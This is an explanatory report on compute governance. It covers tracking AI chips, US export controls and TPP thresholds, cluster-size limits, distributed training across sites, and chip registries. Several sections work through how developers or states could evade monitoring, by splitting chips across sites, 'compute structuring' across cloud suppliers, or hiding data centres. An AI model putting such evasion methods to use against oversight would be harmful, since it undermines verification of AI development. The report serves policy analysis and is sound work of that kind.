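# Tracking Where AI Chips Are: What Compute Governance Needs and What Export Controls Already Provide

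## Why governments want to know where AI chips are

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence by monitoring or controlling the hardware it runs on. That hardware consists mainly of AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Developers of the leading AI models use tens of thousands of these chips, so a government that knows where large groups of them are located also knows roughly who could train such a model. Researchers have proposed chip registries, data centre inspections, and treaties that would rely on both, but no such treaty exists. The United States has restricted foreign sales of the most powerful chips since October 2022, for military and foreign-policy reasons, and to enforce those restrictions its officials have to collect much of the information that treaty inspectors would need.

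### From one chip to a cluster

AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using GPUs to train AI systems around 2010. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI hardware, tracks five groups of chips that it believes make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power: Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, AMD's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and Huawei's AI chips. Because these chips differ a good deal in speed, Epoch AI compares each one's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point today. It then states the total in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips.

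A current AI model is a neural network, which uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. Chips run a batch of examples through the network, measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculate a small correction for every weight, and repeat with the next batch. This work consists of additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of these operations usually measures the size of a training run.

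*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. It reports that the computation behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and rose by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and joining them into larger clusters.

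A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years for such a run. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2023. At peak speed, those chips would finish the run in about two months, though in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the cluster would need more than 25 megawatts of electricity, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

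The chips also need fast connections to each other. Each chip does part of the work, and they must frequently combine their corrections to the model's weights before any of them can continue. Slow links leave expensive hardware idle, so developers put the chips in one large data centre and connect them with very fast cables. A group of chips networked closely enough to work on one job is called a cluster. Running a finished model is much less demanding, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. Twenty thousand chips in one data centre could train a leading model, but they would be of little use for that if each sat in a different office. Compute governance can therefore focus on large concentrations of chips and mostly ignore single ones, although training spread over several sites makes it harder to decide what to count.

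### Why watch the hardware at all

Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the sale and use of AI, like those for most products, but doubt that they would suffice for the gravest risks. A trained model is a file that thieves can copy or its developer can publish, and each copy then runs on few enough chips to escape notice. Some of the harms Sastry and colleagues worry about also spread well beyond the place where the model runs. For example, a model's design for a new pathogen can be sent anywhere. A model might also do damage inside the company that built it, before its release. Each of these is a reason for a regulator to know about a dangerous model while it is still being trained, which means watching what goes into training.

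Sastry and colleagues think computing power is the one of those inputs that a government can actually watch, and they point to four properties. It is detectable, because a large training cluster fills an industrial building and can draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the network. It is quantifiable, since an official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth on a specification sheet. It also comes from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

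The other inputs to AI are harder to measure and control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and governments cannot withdraw them once they are public. The American attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s failed. Talent is hard to measure, and people have civil liberties that limit how far governments can control them. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that arms control worked for nuclear weapons because they were physical objects that could be counted, whereas AI is digital and evolves in people's minds. Chips partly answer this objection because the largest AI models are trained on physical machines that can be counted, even though AI as a whole cannot.

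The argument for watching chips applies to the largest general-purpose models, and it is stronger now than it is likely to be later. Detectability is probably the weakest of the four properties, because an owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and because most large data centres hold ordinary computers and look much the same from above as those that hold AI chips. Algorithms also improve, so each year it takes fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, and some narrow but dangerous systems, such as those in biology, never needed many. The concentration of suppliers may not last either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) accepts that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but argues that the period in which so few companies make the chips is ending, and that the technical controls a treaty would most need could take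 about as long to develop and deploy as that period has left.

### Four separate facts

The question of where AI chips are combines four things that governments may want to know: how many chips there are, where they are, who owns them, and who uses them. A government can know any of these without knowing the others.

Public estimates identify the owners of far more AI chips than they locate. Epoch AI infers the world total from company accounts and analysts' estimates, because exact sales figures are often missing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the total for January 2026, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI total of 20.2 million. (The paper refers to chips, but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Google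 with about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world total.) Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78%, to an owner. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. That search covered only large sites that are visible in public sources, and a government with subpoenas and satellites would do better. Still, the gap between 78% and 15% suggests that a record of who bought the chips falls far short of showing where they are.

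The owner of a chip is also often not its user. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not own the chips they use. They rent chips in somebody else's data centre and send instructions to them over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. Even a perfect register of owners would therefore not show who is using the chips.

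To check how much computation a developer reports using for a training run, an official needs to know which chips the developer used and for how long. Cloud companies have this information because they bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^25 operations, the size above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. If the developer was billed for 20,000 H100s for sixty days, it could have performed up to 10^26 operations, ten times what it declared. Chips never reach their peak rate in practice, but an official would still have reason to ask about a tenfold gap. Nobody routinely makes this comparison at present. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

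To enforce a law or licence that caps how much computing power one company or country may hold, a government needs to know how many chips the holder has and who is responsible for any excess. Sastry and colleagues propose a registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. An auditor could then see where a chip dropped out of the record and who held it last. They think secret production would be hard to arrange because it is so difficult to build a plant anywhere near the state of the art.

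In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI development. They find that locating the chips is often necessary before verifying anything else about them. Their simplest scheme needs no new technology. Each state declares its data centres and the chips inside, inspectors check a random sample against the declaration, and cameras make sure that nothing leaves between visits. A state can be confident that its rival has no secret programme if nearly all the chips in the world are accounted for and are verifiably doing something else, so the chips that matter most are the ones missing from the declaration. Scher and Thiergart would look for these mainly by following chips from the factory, since they expect hidden data centres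 to be too hard to find.

In an emergency, governments need different information because they have little time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can trace a harmful output to a particular model, they could go to the company whose chips are running it, have the system shut down, and learn who deployed it. Authorities already do this with websites that sell illegal drugs, going to the company that hosts the server because the people behind the site are anonymous. Investigators would need to know who owns the chips and who is using them. They would also need the chips' location if the owner refuses to cooperate or the chips are under another government's jurisdiction. Knowing the total number of chips in the world would not help.

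None of the four facts shows what the chips are computing. A cluster of 50,000 chips may be training a new model or running an existing one for customers, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that running existing models takes up the majority of AI computing power. It is hard to determine what a chip is computing because it receives only very low-level instructions, and the job may contain trade secrets or personal data that its owner has a right to protect. The four facts do allow an official to rule out some possibilities. For example, a company that had access to 500 chips for a month did not train a frontier model on them. The facts can rarely establish that a company did train one, and methods for distinguishing kinds of work are a separate and much less mature field.

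Collecting even this much information carries risks. A single file showing who holds and who rents large amounts of computing power would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, and a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse it. Sastry and colleagues take these objections seriously, and disagree among themselves about which of the measures they describe are desirable. Their main safeguard is to apply the rules only to industrial quantities of AI chips, leaving out individuals and small users. That seems right for privacy, since very few individuals own as many as a thousand H100s. It does less to protect against espionage, because spies would be most interested in the large holdings.

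### What export controls have to do with it

An export control is a rule against sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the purpose. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods, which excludes freight forwarders and other intermediaries. The end use is what that person intends to do with the goods. One part of the EAR, BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), restricts exports based on end user and end use, for example where the goods would serve a foreign military-intelligence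 agency or go into certain supercomputers.

The first controls on AI chips as a class date from 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created category 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them. A licence was now required to export these items to China, re-export them there from a third country, or transfer them between parties within China, and BIS said it would review most applications with a presumption of denial. A separate control covered certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, even if they would not otherwise have needed a licence. BIS cited China's military modernisation, the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as its reasons. It revised the rules in October 2023 and has amended them since, but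 3A090 was still part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in August 2026.

Officials enforcing a rule like this need most of the facts that compute governance requires, so they collect them whether or not anyone agrees on AI safety. BIS cannot tell whether a shipment was lawful without knowing what the chips were, how many there were, where they went and who received them. Because the rule also covers later transfers, BIS has reason to keep asking after the first sale. The answers roughly establish the number of chips, their location and their owner. The user is harder to identify, since the company that takes delivery may rent the chips to someone else.

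The US executive order of October 2023, which was justified by AI safety and security, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. That requirement lost its basis when a new administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Ansari records. The chip controls, which rest on rivalry with China, survived the change of government. A verification treaty would be even more fragile than the reporting requirement. Scher and Thiergart assume, for the sake of argument, that such a treaty would have worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Export enforcement doesn't need that degree of political will or China's consent.

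This is a claim about what enforcement requires, and actual enforcement may fall well short of it. Ansari criticizes the controls for assuming three abilities they don't supply: checking the end use after the sale, noticing when chips reach a forbidden buyer through a third country (known as diversion), and stopping that buyer from renting equivalent computing power remotely. The criticism is fair, and it also explains why an export agency would want to know where chips are long after they have left the factory. Export records have several limits as a tool for AI governance, including that they don't cover chips that never leave the United States.

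The export controls that help governments track chips may also change where chips are made and used. By keeping chips out of some countries, they concentrate computing power in the others. Scher and Thiergart think this would help any future treaty, because fewer governments would have to take part. Others fear that the controls push China to make its own chips sooner, which would break up the concentrated supply chain that makes counting feasible. Sastry and colleagues report this concern and the counterargument that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. Either way, an AI chip made in a Chinese factory and installed by a Chinese company will normally not appear in an American exporter's records.

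## Deciding which chips and clusters to count

Counting AI chips requires a unit of computing power, because a thousand new chips can do several times the work of a thousand old ones. It also requires a minimum cluster size, because nobody can inspect every building with a few chips. If the minimum is too high, a dangerous training run can stay below it, and if it is too low, inspectors have tens of thousands of buildings to check. Both choices involve simple arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

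### Measuring a chip

US export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same measure in a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI much more capable than people. They define it as:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

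The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The formula ignores the higher speed that chip makers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, but because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a maker can't raise a chip's TPP by quoting the faster figure. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both.

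Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips being counted. A threshold of 12,000,000 affects what data centres must find out about their customers. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that is about 758 H100s.

TPP leaves out memory, although a chip can't do arithmetic while it waits for data from memory. BIS partly allowed for this in its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), which eased the review of applications to sell certain chips to China, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than speed overall, but they limit both.

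### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run, in operations, is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, therefore takes about 2,900 H100s, and a run of 10^26 takes about 29,000. The 758 H100s that make up 12,000,000 TPP would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in the same time, slightly less than the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they counted as near the state of the art in August 2025.

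The answer is sensitive to the assumed 40% utilisation and 100 days of training. A developer who ran 758 H100s for a year would reach 9.5 × 10^24. In their own examples, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under those conditions each chip does two and a half times as much, and 758 of them would pass 10^25 in about five months. So 758 H100s stay safely below 10^25 only if developers keep training runs short or stick to 16-bit arithmetic.

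### Where proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four give a numerical threshold. Three of those set a size above which a cluster needs monitoring or a licence: 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues, 10^17 operations a second in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and 10^18 in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table converts these to H100s at 16-bit speed and applies the assumptions above. If the two speed limits refer to 8-bit operations, the number of H100s halves.

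| Threshold | H100s | Operations in 100 days | Sites of this size needed for 10^26 operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 5.5 × 10^22 | about 1,800 |
| Miotti and colleagues: 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 | about 290 |
| 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | about 758 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 39 |
| Aguirre: 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 |

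All three proposals limit training as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. On their optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24, so a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both require a licence for runs above 10^25. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' hardware limit would need almost eight years to finish such a run, but one at Aguirre's could finish in about 290 days, which leaves little margin against a developer willing to wait.

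Scher and colleagues also worry about further training of existing models, many of which are free to download, and would prohibit it above 10^23 operations. About 29 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days. To catch such training, a regulator would have to look at far smaller clusters than those needed to train a leading model from scratch.

A lower threshold covers many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The same estimate puts the number drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. The number that could hold 1,000 H100s lies between these ranges, and there is no estimate of how many could hold 16. These figures cover data centres of every kind and are probably too low, since they miss many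 company-owned and Chinese sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. There must therefore be far fewer AI clusters than data centres, but an inspector does not know in advance which buildings to rule out.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that smaller clusters are harder to find, and they chose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents partly because they thought a lower one would be even harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. They also suggest introducing the limit in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would keep the workload within what inspectors can handle, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller sites.

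### What counts as one cluster

A minimum cluster size needs a rule for where one cluster ends and the next begins. Counting each building as one cluster is the easiest rule to inspect, but an owner can evade it by splitting the chips between two buildings. Scher and colleagues therefore treat chips as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or they are networked to work on a job together. Three servers of eight H100s each in one building would count as a cluster, even if no cable joined them. They chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The third condition also covers slower links, but an inspector has to know what the chips are doing to apply it.

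Export officials usually count by buyer, shipment or country. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, counted in all three ways. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the rule as defunct. The rule exempted small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per end user a year, or 1,700 H100s, according to the BIS licence notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. For some shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the buyer's written assurances before export, according to a summary on JD Supra. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reported a country quota of 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

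The licence notice described the smallest of these amounts as well below what the most advanced models need. That was true of a single year's purchases, but the allowance was annual and did not cap the total a buyer could own. A buyer who used all of it three years running would have had 5,100 H100s, enough for 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

Counting by owner also misses developers who rent. Ansari describes "compute structuring", in which a developer rents from several cloud companies and keeps each contract below the size that triggers a report. The term comes from banking, where customers split deposits to avoid reporting rules. Detecting compute structuring would require adding up one customer's use across all its suppliers, and no single supplier has the information to do that.

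### Training across distant sites

Splitting chips into separate groups would be a poor way to evade a threshold if the groups could not train one model together. Until recently, slow links between sites mostly prevented such training, but companies with very fast private links can now train one model across several buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained in more than one data centre, though the companies have not published the distances involved. The paper predicts more training across sites, because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place.

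A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the need for fast links. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for a number of steps without contacting the others. It then sends out the change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, update the shared model, and start the next round from the result. With 30 steps between exchanges, they communicate a thirtieth as often, and they can also compress each message.

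Covenant-72B is the largest training run over the public internet that its developers know of (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). It trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which works out to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Up to 20 participants contributed at any time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s and assumed speeds of no more than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Their chips computed for 20 minutes, exchanged compressed updates for about 70 seconds, and repeated, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. The figure was 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s.

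Time spent computing does not show how much the model learned from each operation. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary data centre. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, and Lidin and colleagues note that the models differed in their data and training recipes. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They trained models of up to 9 billion weights both conventionally and across loosely linked groups of chips. Eight such groups matched conventional training, with roughly a hundredth of the network traffic in one of their tests. Google's method lets each group continue at its own pace when another slows down or fails. According to a secondhand account in *The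 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method was also used to train a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

Google's main motive was reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single tightly linked system. The result gives large companies a reason to improve these methods that is unrelated to evasion.

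All of these links are slower than the 25 gigabits a second in the draft treaty, so the speed test would miss them. The table above shows the effect on a limit applied to each site separately. If linking the sites caused no loss of efficiency, 39 sites of 758 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, and four could perform 10^25. The strictest proposal is vulnerable too, because its cap on training is also lower. Reaching 10^24 operations in 100 days takes about 290 H100s, or 19 sites of 16, about as many groups as took part in Covenant-72B. The draft treaty forbids linking sites in this way, but an inspector who visited any one of them would find nothing over the limit.

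These experiments have not yet reached frontier scale. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10^25 operations and less than a two-hundredth of 10^26. Its chips were equivalent to only about 360 H100s (a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100), so a threshold of 758 would have missed the run even if all the chips had been at one site. The experiments also used far fewer than 290 groups, let alone 1,800. The results so far support the conclusion that a per-site limit is already weak against a determined evader with a few dozen sites. This is narrower than the view of Mueller, a sceptic quoted by Ansari, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computers.

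Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists possible responses. Governments could lower the size limit, ask internet providers to look for telltale traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. They could also cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, since each site has to hold a full copy of the model. Scher and colleagues already set such a cap, at 1,280 gigabytes. However, participants in Covenant-72B saved memory on their chips by keeping only the bookkeeping data for the current phase of training there (one set while computing, another while preparing updates to exchange). Scher and Thiergart consider a government that hides 100,000 H100s at 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if the split added 30% to the cost, a figure they chose for illustration, they think a state could easily afford it. They see this as a reason to track the chips themselves as well as the buildings.

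### Why the threshold has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Barnett reports estimates of this algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The number of chips needed falls by the same factor, so two years of threefold progress cuts it to a ninth.

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 29,000 H100s today. If progress is threefold a year, 758 H100s would be enough in a little over three years, and 16 in just under seven. If it is sixtyfold a year, those drops would take about 11 and 22 months. Nobody knows whether the fastest rates could continue that long, but the range is too wide to set a schedule for lowering the thresholds in advance. Scher and colleagues instead propose testing models trained in the monitored range to see what a given amount of computing now achieves. In an emergency, the head of their proposed agency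 could change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need approval from the governments in charge.

Whether the threshold has to fall over time depends on what a government fears. If it fears a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less computing power. If it fears whoever has the most capable model at the time, watching the largest users may be enough, because they benefit from better algorithms too. Scher and Thiergart accept this second point but expect regulators to need to monitor much more computing power over time.

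A threshold in TPP needs no correction for faster chips, but it becomes cheaper to reach as hardware improves. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which would lower the price of 16 H100-equivalents from $500,000 in 2025 to about $135,000 in 2030. The rule would then cover more of the small firms and hobbyists it was designed to spare. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and counting chips would no longer help.

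### Older and consumer chips

Most proposals cover only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and Scher and Thiergart use the export-control definition, which is based on a chip's performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. This keeps the list short and avoids inspections of people's homes, but it also leaves out real computing power. Five chips that are each a fifth as fast as an H100 together have the same total processing performance (TPP) as one H100, but a rule that counts only fast chips would exclude all five.

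Slow links used to make such leftover chips hard to combine, but Douillard and colleagues have made this easier. They trained one model on two types of Google chip, and the slowest groups of chips ran 18% behind the fastest before they added further delays. The results matched those of a version in which every group waited for the others. They present the method as a way to get extra work out of older chips, including distant ones. Consumer cards are a less immediate concern, since each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that people will pool consumer hardware for money, but Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to do this on the scale of a large training run.

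Scher and colleagues avoid having to define an AI chip by counting any chips that could be set up for AI work, once their combined computing power passes the limit. This covers more hardware but is harder to administer, because sellers do not know which chips a buyer will later combine. The choice of which chips to count is also difficult to undo. A government can lower a threshold later, but it cannot easily find chips that companies sold years earlier and kept no record of. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already in circulation, which is a reason to record more kinds of chips than today's threshold requires.

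## Accounting for chips from factory to owner

AI chips are easiest to count near the factory, because only a few companies can make them. From there they pass to server makers, resellers and cloud companies. At each step, more firms handle them and the public record gets worse. A registry would record the movement of individual chips along this route. Without one, outsiders have to use what companies tell their investors to work out where the chips went.

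### From design to data centre

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives their shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Nvidia's share was about 65.5%. The designers know what they ordered from the factory and whom they sold to, but they publish revenue far more often than chip counts.

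All of these companies except Huawei depend on TSMC, which makes almost all advanced logic (the part of a chip that does the calculating), according to Koopmanschap and Barten. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reported that Stanford's AI Index Report for 2026 found the same for leading AI chips. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, so inspectors have another site to visit but would still be dealing with TSMC. A factory makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. It tracks the wafers in numbered lots and tests the chips, since some are always defective.

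An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of stacks (five in an 80-gigabyte H100), so an auditor could check a designer's chip count against the memory makers' sales.

Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS that has no rival at comparable scale, though other firms such as Taiwan's ASE help with assembly and testing. Packaging and memory, rather than the supply of logic, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anyone trying to make unrecorded chips that year would have needed the same packaging and memory that the largest companies were short of. Packaging is also the natural place to start counting chips,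 because before it there are only components, some of them faulty, and after the final test there is a definite number of working chips.

The chips then become harder to track, because Nvidia often sells them through distributors or server makers such as Supermicro. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to this first customer. Nvidia then estimates how many of the chips will end up with the big cloud companies, so its figures for who finally receives the chips are less reliable than its record of first sales and are partly guesswork.

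| Step | Firms | Records that already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Five for most of world output | Factory orders, sales by customer |
| Fabrication | TSMC for almost all advanced logic | Wafer lots, test results |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Sales to chip designers and packagers |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips that pass testing, serial numbers |
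| Server assembly | Several large manufacturers and many smaller ones | Server serial numbers, invoices |
| Distribution | No public list | Invoices, shipping and export papers |
| Data centre | Five companies own 71% of the computing power; at least dozens of others share the rest | Company inventories, warranties |

Most of these records are private, and no authority combines them. Koopmanschap and Barten think someone could. They expect that tracking every new chip, refusing transfers to outsiders and halting any factory that inspectors can't monitor would together be enough today to keep new chips out of unmonitored hands. They assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty.

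China is the obvious gap in an American registry, because Chinese factories can make Huawei's chips and would not report them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Nvidia's total is so large that even this small share is a lot of computing power. The 132,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei shipped in a single quarter are enough for four clusters of 29,000, each able to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

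### How a registry would work

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed tracking chips through the supply chain as part of a scheme for verifying rules on AI training, so that nobody could escape inspection by stockpiling untracked chips. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed a chip registry to enforce export controls. Verifying training rules and enforcing export controls require much the same design for tracking chips.

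The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier once it passes its final test, and enters the identifier, the model and the first buyer in the registry. Nvidia's data-centre chips already have serial numbers that software can read. A label or a number reported by software is fairly easy to fake, so a more secure system would use a secret key built into the chip to prove its identity.

Each time a chip is sold, the seller and the buyer both report the sale, and officials investigate if only one of them does. The server maker records which chips went into which server. The owner reports the building where the server is installed and any later move. When a chip fails or the owner retires it, the owner files a notice of destruction. That notice needs proof, such as the remains of the chip or an independent witness, because otherwise a smuggler could report diverted chips as destroyed.

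Officials then carry out spot checks by drawing identifiers at random and asking the owners to produce those chips. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them. Each random draw has a 1% chance of picking a missing chip, so 300 draws have about a 95% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The number of draws needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on how many chips the company has registered. Spot checks would not reveal a chip that was never registered, which is why registration at the factory matters so much.

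Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as feasible within a year. This seems reasonable for the database. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and most chips would need only a few updates in their lifetime, so the number of entries would be small compared with a national car register's. Getting small resellers in dozens of countries to report truthfully could take much longer.

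Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten give this preference some support by comparing how well each method works as the forbidden cluster gets smaller. Small data centres look like ordinary buildings, so searches fail below a certain size. Chip tracking has no such limit because the registry records each chip separately, although a few chips are easier to steal in transit than many. If all new chips are tracked, a government also has to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement starts.

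### What the public account shows

Epoch AI publishes the fullest public account of who owns AI chips. Of the world total of 20.2 million, 15.7 million have a known owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, 3.36 million belong to everyone else. The five largest owners hold 14.3 million, or 71% of the total. Adding Epoch AI's estimates of 550,000 H100-equivalents for xAI and 852,000 for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gives 15.7 million, which confirms that the other figures are also in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is lower. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents, for instance, are about 520,000 GPUs.

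Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 15.7 million as traced to their owners, but Epoch AI estimated ownership from financial data rather than by following chips. It calculates the number of chips sold from Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices. Nvidia has said several times that its large cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, giving Microsoft 21%, for example. It compares the results with what Microsoft and Meta spent on buildings and equipment, then converts each company's share back into chips. Finally, it raises the largest buyers' counts by 3–6% because they probably pay 5–10% less per chip than others.

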